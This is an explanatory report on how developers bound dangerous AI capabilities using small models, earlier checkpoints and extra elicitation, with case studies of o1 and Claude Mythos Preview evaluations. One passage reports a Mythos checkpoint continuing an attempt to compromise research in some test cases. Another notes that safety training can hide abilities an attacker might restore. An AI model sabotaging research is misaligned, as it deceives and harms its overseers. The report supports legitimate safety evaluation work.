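- If a weaker model fails even with much better tools or extra fine-tuning, will a stronger model with ordinary tools fail too? That depends on whether the help can replace whatever the weaker model lacks.
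- Can one number show which of two models is more capable? Rules about "significantly more capable" models and forecasts from a single trend both need a ranking that holds for the dangerous task, as well as for ability in general. Supporters of direct testing need such a ranking too if they have to choose which models to test first.

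## Whether large models can be predicted from small ones

Developers can predict a large model's pretraining loss quite accurately from small models trained the same way. Safety bounds usually concern success at a particular task, which is harder to predict.

### From compute to loss to success

The usual method has two steps. The developer trains several small models by the recipe planned for the large one, records the compute C and the loss L of each, and fits a power law:

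- L = a × C^(−b) + c

The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks by a fixed proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, about 11% if b is 0.05.

The developer then fits an S-shaped curve that turns loss into a success rate S:

- S = f + r / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here f is the score a model would get by guessing, r is how far scores can rise above f, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. At high loss, models do little better than guessing. Scores rise quickly as loss falls past L₀, then level off. To predict the large model's score, the developer uses the power law to estimate the model's loss from its planned compute, then uses the S-curve to convert that loss into a score.

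Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to predict the benchmark scores of two models with about 7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained 16 small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute needed for the two large ones. They measured loss on the correct answers to each benchmark's questions instead of on ordinary text. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the true score, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points.

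These conditions were favourable, because the small models had the same architecture and training data as the large ones, and the researchers left out two other benchmarks whose results were too noisy. They also found that predictions for the large model tended to be worse when a small model's loss on a benchmark fluctuated a lot between its last few checkpoints. A developer can check for such fluctuations before relying on a prediction.

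### Why one low score is not enough

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) describe a simpler, direct relationship between compute and success that earlier studies had observed. The log-odds of success, ln(S / (1 − S)), rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope varies by task and model family.

Suppose a small model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, or log-odds of about −3.9. If the log-odds rise by 3 with every tenfold increase in compute, a model with four times the compute will succeed about 11% of the time. If they rise by 6, it will succeed about 43% of the time.

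| Compute relative to the tested model | Log-odds rise by 3 per tenfold | Log-odds rise by 6 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Same | 2% | 2% |
| 4 times | 11% | 43% |
| 10 times | 29% | 89% |

Both columns include a score of 2%, so the developer cannot tell from that score which one applies. If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, the fourfold model is well below the threshold in one column and far above it in the other.

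The developer can estimate the slope by testing an even smaller model, but this takes many attempts. A model with a quarter of the compute would succeed about three times in a thousand attempts on the shallower slope, and probably not at all on the steeper one. A thousand attempts are easy to run on a maths problem that a computer can mark, but much harder to run on a cyberattack exercise that takes an agent several hours. In fifty attempts, the smaller model would usually score zero on either slope.

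### OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI had already tried the method across a much larger gap in compute while training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after training began, and without using partial results, it predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code with high accuracy.

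OpenAI also registered predictions of GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the group OpenAI chose to show and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

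These results support monotonicity for averages over many problems. OpenAI found that success on individual problems occasionally fell as models grew. The company also fitted its curve only to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low success rates are hard to measure. That restriction was reasonable for planning a training run, but safety teams are often most concerned about tasks that the small models never complete, and the GPT-4 predictions provide no evidence about those.

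### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Their finding is consistent with monotonicity, since the larger models did better, but it makes a growth limit hard to justify from small models' results.

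A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergence might be a "mirage" caused by the choice of score, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. If a score counts only perfect answers, steady improvement can look like a jump, as in the ten-step attack described earlier. A score that gave partial credit would have shown the gradual improvement.

This is encouraging for a developer only up to a point. An attacker benefits from a completed attack, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. The developer can use the smoother score to predict success at each step, but must then convert that prediction into a rate of completed attacks, and a small error at each step becomes a large error over ten steps.

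Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a model can give the right answer a higher probability without getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. They found that some abilities appeared only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table among the tasks on which performance still jumped under a different scoring method.

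Later work suggests that luck explains part of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The seed determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle the longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

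The proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Training only one model at each size could therefore produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting part of it at random and retraining it 80 times. Every copy of a model three times as large learned to answer in the required format.

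This matters for bounds because a developer usually trains its largest model once. If a run of that size has a one-in-five chance of learning a dangerous skill, the average over many runs would be a poor guide to the single run the developer gets. Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast should cover both the chance that the model learns the skill and how well it would perform if it did. They also found a task on which, over some ranges of model size, average accuracy fell as size increased while the successful runs kept improving. Monotonicity can therefore hold for what models of a given size can learn but fail for their average performance.

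A low score can also hide how close a model is to gaining an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering a handful of attention heads, the parts of a model that pick out which earlier words to draw on, brought out abilities before they would have appeared in ordinary training. The paper also describes a hypothesis for how loss can fall smoothly while individual skills jump. It proposes that models learn many separate skills abruptly but at different times, so the sum of the jumps looks smooth.

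Developers may be able to predict some jumps in ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump occur in weaker models. By fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data, they could sometimes predict whether models with up to four times the compute would do better than chance without fine-tuning. They tested this on four standard benchmarks where larger models had already made the jump. A fourfold increase is small, but Anthropic's policy once allowed a step of that size between full tests.

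### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported on a prize for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt first gives examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then presents a bet whose result was a matter of luck, such as a bad bet that won. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their results will get this one wrong.

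Several models did worse on hindsight neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance also recovered in large enough models on six of eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. When the prompt included one worked example, scores on all the tasks either leveled off or recovered with size, so part of the decline came from how the models were prompted.

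Scores on these tasks do not always rise with model size, so a bound can fail whether the proxy is weaker or stronger than the target. If the proxies are weaker and their scores fall with size, a fitted curve will predict an even lower score for the target, although performance is about to recover. If the proxy is stronger, the smaller target may outperform it, so the proxy's score is not an upper bound on the target's. A developer who sees scores fall as models grow should therefore investigate the test rather than take the decline as evidence that larger models will be safe.

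The prize sought out tasks with this behaviour, so its results do not show how common it is.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for where predictability disappears between a model's loss and its test score. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, tracing each question through the scoring steps.

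On a benchmark of school science questions, the probability a model assigned to the text of the correct answer was closely related to compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share of questions with a correlation this high fell to about 40% when the scorer compared the correct answer with the wrong ones, and fell further when the scorer marked each question only as right or wrong.

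Test scores are hard to predict from small models because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and one wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability. To predict the score, a developer would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think may be possible.

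This problem affects multiple-choice quizzes about dangerous knowledge more than tasks such as breaking into a server, which don't come with a short list of wrong answers. It may also explain why Bhagia and colleagues, who used only multiple-choice questions, predicted results well on some benchmarks and poorly on others.

### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

Ruan and colleagues used 77 public models from 21 families instead of training small models themselves. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so the researchers measured each model's progress by its scores on ordinary benchmarks rather than by its compute. They fitted curves to the 47 models that had used the least compute and used them to predict how the other 30 would perform.

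Ruan and colleagues applied this method to four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word puzzles and arithmetic. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps turned into steep but smooth S-curves. Ruan and colleagues could often use models that did only slightly better than guessing to predict where the steep part would begin. Predictions from compute alone were much less accurate.

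The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September, they compared the predictions with results from 20 newer models, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the researchers could not adjust the formulas after seeing the results.

However, the method requires the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the model must already exist. It can help a developer decide whether to run an expensive test, but not whether to train the model. It also assumes that those benchmarks measure the abilities the difficult task requires.

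Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast a new model's benchmark scores without using any of its other scores. They compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting how the best newer ones would score on six benchmarks. Predicting benchmark scores directly from compute gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best method used a model's release date to predict a measure of its general ability, then used that measure to predict the benchmark score. Its error was about 8 points, compared with about 20 for the worst method.

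They used the runner-up, which needs only public data, to forecast how AI agents would do in January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, they predicted 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, they predicted 55% and 66%.

The difference between those pairs of figures is larger than the typical error in the backtests. Measured results show a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with the researchers' own scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The backtests included no agent tasks, so they do not show how accurate the agent forecasts were likely to be. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their figures might be too low because they had not allowed for models that spend more computing power on each answer.

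### How far a fitted curve reaches

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, provide some of the best results over a short distance. The researchers, who are at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including maths and programming. They skipped the loss altogether and fitted one power law from compute to the logarithm of the score:

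- −ln(S) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice questions, they first adjusted S so that guessing scored zero. Their predictions for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any in the fit were off by about 2 points on average. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, on a benchmark of school maths problems.

Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting a model's loss first, and then its score from the loss, is less accurate than predicting the score directly, because the errors of the two steps add up. Bhagia and colleagues had found direct prediction less accurate, with errors of more than 30 points. The two groups used different formulas, and for the results above Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed. The number of steps may therefore matter less than the choice of formula and whether the models share a consistent training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues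 also excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such low scores varied too much.

Tasks in which the model writes its own answer are closer to what an attacker would want from it. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used two sets of maths problems to measure the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. They then tried to predict this chance for the model trained with the most compute in a family, using models trained with progressively less. Predictions from compute were reliable if the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, or about a thirtieth for 10,000 attempts per problem.

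The researchers also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model assigns to a full written correct solution. The curve stayed much the same even when they fitted it to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were no more accurate overall than those based on compute. This measure is attractive for dangerous tasks because a model that never solves a problem still assigns its solution some probability. However, the developer needs a written solution and would still have to predict the probability the target will assign to it before the target exists. All the results come from Pythia, a family of older models, so they may not apply to others.

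Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* that curves from very small models often mislead because small models are much more sensitive than large ones to the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, the researchers found no power law. With 64 they found one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate law. Trying so many combinations was practical because the models had only 4 to 34 million parameters.

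Even with careful tuning, the law extrapolated well over only about one order of magnitude. Curves fitted to separate samples of 128 training runs agreed near the data but spread apart further out. Most of this spread comes from the constant c in the power law. It has little effect on small models, so their results barely constrain it, but it dominates the prediction for a very large one. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) adds that real loss curves bend away from a single power law, and that fitting the bend from a narrow range of small models magnifies noise into large errors.

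OpenAI's successful predictions across at least a thousandfold difference in scale show that longer extrapolations can work. But its best result was for loss, and its programming prediction covered only problems that the small models could already solve.

### How often the curves fail

A developer who reads only about successful predictions may overestimate how often predictions succeed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results other researchers had collected on 46 benchmark tasks. On just 18 tasks (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it jumped, got worse, rose and fell, was noisy, or showed no trend.

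The category a task falls into can depend on details of the experiment. Results on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

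The 39% figure therefore describes current practice on one collection of tasks, and better methods might raise it. The main implication for a safety case is that the developer has to show that performance on the particular dangerous task scales predictably in the developer's own setup, since a good scaling curve for another task isn't enough.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) got better predictions by replacing the fixed formula with a small neural network. They trained it on the histories of many training runs, then had it predict the rest of a new run from the first fifth. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. The S-curves' error was about four times as large on model families not in the data as on a new run of a familiar recipe.

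Most of this evidence also comes from fairly easy tests. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers had not tested earlier laws of this kind on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These tasks are closer than common-sense questions to the abilities that a safety policy covers.

### Fitting the upper edge instead of the average

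Most of these studies fit a curve through the middle of the results. Suppose models with a certain amount of compute score 40% on average, but the best of them reach 60%. The curve predicts 40%, and about half the models will score higher. That prediction is fine for planning a budget, but an upper bound has to cover the better models too, since the target may be one of them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, show how to fit the upper edge of benchmark scores. They used about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, grouped by pretraining compute, with whatever post-training they had later received. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that about 98% of models should fall below. The fit penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes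 the curve up to that level.

The researchers fitted the curves to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four benchmarks, the proportion of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult maths problems, too many new models scored above the curve, because better methods kept raising the best achievable score at a given amount of compute. A curve for such a task goes out of date quickly, so a developer has to allow for future methods as well as future compute.

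The study also makes monotonicity look more plausible, at least for the best models. Models straight from pretraining often scored lower than others trained with less compute. After post-training, the upper edge of scores rose with compute much more consistently. A single model can do badly for many reasons, but the edge reflects what someone managed to achieve with that much compute.

However, Zhang and colleagues tested their curves on newer models only within the range of compute that the older ones had covered. They showed that a curve can remain valid for later models of similar size, but not that it extends to larger ones. They also caution that a kind of model that is rare in the data could lie above the curve. A leading developer with unpublished training methods might well produce such a model, so the developer would need to add a margin to a curve fitted to public models.

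A developer with only a dozen small models of its own has too few to fit a 98th percentile directly. It can instead estimate how uncertain its curve is, train several small models with different seeds to see how much the results vary, and use the upper end of the resulting range. METR did something similar when it took the 97.5th percentile of its projections for OpenAI.

### When extrapolation works

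In all the successful predictions, the small models followed the same recipe as the large one, the gap in compute was small for the task, and the small models already had some success at it.

The small models should share the large model's data, architecture and tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues expect two models with the same loss to have similar abilities if their pretraining data is the same, but when the data changes, equal loss no longer implies similar abilities. Most of these studies tested models straight after pretraining, whereas much of what a current model can do on maths, programming or agent tasks comes from post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training made a large difference on difficult maths but little on a test of general knowledge. To predict a finished model, a developer would have to give the small models the same post-training and test them with the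 same scaffold.

There is good evidence that small models can predict how models with about seven to ten times as much compute will do on ordinary benchmarks, and some evidence that they can do so across a factor of a hundred on maths problems. A fourfold increase is well within that range, which supports the lighter checks that some developers use between full tests. But the worked example shows that even a fourfold increase can raise a model's performance from 2% to 43% if performance on the task climbs steeply with compute, so the developer still has to measure the slope.

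A developer can extrapolate from small models only if they score measurably above zero at several sizes. OpenAI restricted its fit to problems that every small model could solve, and Krajewski and colleagues left out scores close to chance. Dangerous tasks often fail this condition, because safety policies typically set their thresholds at tasks that no existing model can complete. The developer can sometimes get scores above zero by allowing many more attempts, scoring the steps of the task separately or measuring the probability of a known solution. Each method replaces the original task with a related measure, and the developer then has to show how that measure relates to success at the original task.

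If all the small models still score zero, the developer can fit a curve only by assuming how steep it is. A very cautious assumption might give a useful bound when the large model is not much larger than the small ones. When it is much larger, the same assumption would allow almost any result, and the developer would do better to test the large model itself at intervals during training.

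## Whether an earlier checkpoint can speak for the finished model

A late checkpoint shares the finished model's pretraining and usually most of its post-training, so it is a much closer proxy than a small model. But the developer may keep training after the last test, usually to make the model more useful.

### What can change after the last test

Further reinforcement learning can improve the model's reasoning or tool use. The developer may also train it to follow instructions and formats more reliably, or change how long it thinks before answering. Some late changes reduce ability, such as storing the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run.

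A model's abilities can depend on how much text it is allowed to process, even if its weights stay the same. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reported that the model got further through a simulated attack when it could process more text, up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. If a developer tests a checkpoint with a low token limit and releases the model with a higher one, it has tested a weaker system than it released.

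Safety training can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI (2025) asked o3-mini long questions about creating biological threats. The released version reliably refused, while a version without the final safety training could answer quite well. The version that does not refuse is the better proxy for what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards, although its post-training differs from the released model's.

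### Why following instructions affects an agent's score

An agent acts by writing commands in an exact format so that the scaffold can read and run them. Small errors compound over a long task, as in the ten-step attack described earlier. If a task takes 20 commands and a single malformed one ruins the attempt, raising the share of correctly formatted commands from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing without a formatting error from about 36% to about 82%. Real agents can often recover from an error, so the effect is usually smaller, but OpenAI's hacking exercises allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, which gives an agent many chances to make mistakes.

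Formatting trouble can completely hide a model's ability. o3-mini scored 0% on a test of reproducing code changes that OpenAI's employees had made. OpenAI suspected poor instruction following and confusion about the tool format, because the model kept calling a nonexistent tool despite repeated corrections. The score is therefore poor evidence about whether o3-mini could write the code.

METR had similar trouble when it tested an early checkpoint of OpenAI's o1. It estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. If an agent succeeds at 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious, turning half of those spurious failures into successes would raise its score to 61%.

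### The release of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. In the system card published that day, OpenAI (2024) rated o1 Medium risk overall. The model was rated Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and for autonomy, which covers abilities such as acquiring resources and improving itself. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed the release of models rated Medium or below.

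Readers noticed that o1 had done no better than o1-preview, the version released in September, on several of the danger tests:

| Test | o1-preview | o1 as tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
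| Winning at least a bronze medal in machine-learning competitions | 37% | 24% |

The models had 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and 10 at each competition. The analyst Dylan Patel suggested that OpenAI had lowered the precision of the weights or cut the thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

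Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected this exchange and argued that Roon's reassurance made matters worse. The danger tests were supposed to establish that the released model was safe, and an employee was now saying it was more capable than the model OpenAI had tested. Roon countered that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities. But certifying a model as safe requires an upper bound on its abilities, so underestimating them is a more serious mistake in a danger test than in an advertisement.

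Mowshowitz also complained that the card did not disclose the problem. The original card did describe the model in OpenAI's danger tests as "near-final" and did say that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, but these remarks were in separate places, and the card did not explain what had changed since the tests.

On 19 December OpenAI (2024) added an explanation to the card, saying that it had run its danger tests and the outside red teaming on a near-final checkpoint. It had used the 5 December release to test for refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), false statements and bias. This corrected Mowshowitz's guess that the refusal tests had also used the earlier checkpoint. The explanation was already out of date, because on 17 December OpenAI had launched an improved o1 that the card did not cover.

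### OpenAI's reasoning

OpenAI said it applied the checkpoint's results to the release because the base model was the same and the later changes were incremental improvements in post-training, including better following of formats and instructions.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the card's explanation of the hacking scores. OpenAI said o1 scored below o1-preview largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. The company had therefore identified a weakness that lowered the checkpoint's score, reduced that weakness before release, and kept the old score as evidence about the released model.

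OpenAI could reply that o1-preview did not have this weakness and was still rated Low for cybersecurity. If instruction following explained the whole difference between the models, fixing it would only have brought o1 up to o1-preview's level. But o1 may also have been better at reasoning, and then fixing the weakness could have taken it past that level. The early checkpoint succeeded at a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model complete.

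### Whether any of o1's ratings was wrong

The card has no danger-test results for the released o1, so outsiders cannot check the model's ratings directly. Mowshowitz said he would not be surprised if the model deserved a Medium rating in more areas, but he would be surprised if it deserved a High one. Under OpenAI's policy, only a High rating would have blocked the release. Mowshowitz was more worried that the same mistakes could later lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium.

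A later measurement suggests that o1 was better at software engineering than the December card indicated. In the o3-mini card of January 2025, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 48% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 40.9%. The newer figure comes from 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Even if the earlier run used all 500 and o1 failed all 23 omitted tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 43%. The rest of the gain must have another cause, such as a better model or a change in the test. OpenAI may have tested the 17 December version of o1, since it said its comparison figures for live models came from their latest versions.

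The same card makes it more plausible that o1 deserved a Medium rating for autonomy. OpenAI gave o3-mini that rating, citing its performance on SWE-bench Verified. The launched o3-mini scored 39% with the simple scaffold that OpenAI also used for o1, which scored 48%. With an internal scaffold that had better tools, o3-mini reached its top score of 61%. OpenAI published no score for o1 with those tools, and had said in December that o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files. These results don't show whether o1 would have reached Medium with comparable tools.

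The scaffold made a bigger difference than the checkpoint in these tests. o3-mini gained 22 points with the better tools, although OpenAI used a slightly different checkpoint for that run. The o1 score rose about 7 points between the two cards. Retesting the released o1 with the old scaffold would have fixed the checkpoint problem but not the larger problem of the weaker scaffold.

### How OpenAI tested o3-mini

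OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and ran most of the tests on the launched version. It used a near-final checkpoint for the outside red teaming and for two tests in which people judged how persuasive the model's writing was, and it listed these exceptions in the card. It again explained that the base model was the same and the later changes were small.

The exceptions were mostly tests involving people, which are slow to repeat. One persuasion test used 3,000 human ratings. A developer can rerun automated tests much more easily, so this was a sensible division of effort. However, the outside experts had not examined the exact model released to the public.

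The top score on SWE-bench Verified, 61%, also came from a non-final checkpoint, but this is less of a concern because the score was high. The finished model can probably fix about as many of the bugs, unless the last stage of training damaged the skill. OpenAI used the checkpoint's score as a lower bound, which led to a more cautious rating.

### The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, having decided against a general release, it gave a later version to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Outside evaluators tested both versions, often using the same name for both.

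The AI Security Institute's first report, in April, described The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute commented that later versions of one model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

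These counts are small. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is in the same direction, but three successes in ten attempts is also weak evidence of a large gain.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead. The two versions were therefore roughly four months of progress apart, though the wide intervals make the exact gap uncertain.

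Part of the public argument about Mythos Preview came from the difference between its early and April versions. Some people said it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI concluded that they may have been right about the early version. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, so the April version's advantage over GPT-5.5 became clear only on harder tests.

The main published evaluations used these versions:

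| Evaluation | Version of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | Final, unless the card states otherwise |
| METR's time-horizon test, March | Early |
| AI Security Institute, first report | Earlier checkpoint |
| AI Security Institute, May report | Newer checkpoint |
| CTI-REALM, a test of detecting attacks | Early |
| ExploitBench, a test of exploiting browser flaws | April |

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* mentioned that METR had tested an early version. The institute's first report did not, so readers could easily have assumed the results described the version Anthropic had just announced.

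This case differs from o1 because Anthropic based its own assessment on the final version and restricted access to it. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model and considers the trend during training as well as the results for the release candidates. But a government that relied only on the institute's April report would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

Behaviour can change between checkpoints too. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued an attempt to compromise research in 12% of cases in Anthropic's test, and a later one did so in 7%. The later checkpoint behaved better on this test, but the April version was more capable at hacking than the early one, so a developer cannot assume that a checkpoint errs in the same direction on every question.

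### Smaller gaps and falls in ability

The gap between checkpoints is sometimes smaller than it was for Mythos Preview. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included scores for unnamed internal models, two of which had the same dates as public models. dprkay inferred that each of the two was another checkpoint of the public model with the same date. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

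METR did not confirm the pairing, and two pairs are too few to show what is typical. Because the index measures general ability, it could also miss a large gain in one skill, such as hacking.

Further training can also make a model worse at some things. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model after pretraining on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the later checkpoint scored more than 2% lower than the earlier one on several standard benchmarks, because longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive to later changes. The latest checkpoint in a training run is therefore not always the best one to build on.

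Safety training may also reduce a model's abilities. The version of o1 without safety training won at least a bronze medal in 27% of the machine-learning competitions, compared with 24% for the version that had it. The difference is small enough to be chance.

If an ability declines between the tested checkpoint and the finished model, an upper bound is easier to defend because the checkpoint was the stronger system. The developer still has to find out whether the ability is gone or only suppressed. If a little fine-tuning or a different prompt restores it, an attacker may be able to restore it too.

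### When a checkpoint is a fair proxy

Sharing a base model is weak evidence that two checkpoints have similar abilities, since much of what an agent can do comes from post-training. A small amount of further training can also have a large effect if it removes a single obstacle that caused most of the failures.

A checkpoint is a fairer proxy if the testers have already removed such obstacles, either by fine-tuning it on the tool format or by using a scaffold that corrects malformed commands. If the checkpoint still fails, later improvements in following instructions should add little to its score. Testing o1's checkpoint this way would have answered most of the objection to OpenAI's reasoning before the release version existed.

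The developer can check for other changes with a quick benchmark comparison, like those some companies run between models, giving both versions the same thinking time. It should also run the finished model at the longest thinking time that users will have. If the tasks are too easy, the comparison would miss a gain like the one in Mythos Preview.

Comparing the versions task by task makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the finished model solves 12 that the checkpoint failed and fails 2 that the checkpoint solved. If the versions had attempted different tasks, this net gain of 10 points could easily be chance. Because they attempted the same tasks, only the 14 with different outcomes matter. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1% of the time.

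The developer should also read a sample of the failures. If the checkpoint failed mostly because it wrote malformed commands and the finished model fails because it cannot find the weakness in the software, the two have different limits even if their scores are similar. Scores from several earlier checkpoints also help, because if they were still rising at the last test, they have probably risen further since.

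If these comparisons show no gain on the relevant tasks and the checkpoint was well below the threshold, the developer has a reasonable case for keeping the results of slow tests such as expert red teaming. If they show a gain, the old results no longer support an upper bound, and the developer should repeat the slow tests in the areas where the model improved.

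## Whether a weaker model with more help can stand in for a stronger one

Testers can give a model more help than its users will have, such as extra fine-tuning or a hundred attempts at each task. If it still fails, that is evidence that it would also fail after later improvements, and perhaps that a somewhat stronger successor would fail too.

METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement. Covering later improvements to the same model is easier than covering a successor. The help raises the measured score, so the developer can make a smaller allowance for what the test missed. To cover a successor, the help must also make up for everything the successor does better, which may include skills that no amount of help brings out in the weaker model.

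### Measuring help in units of compute

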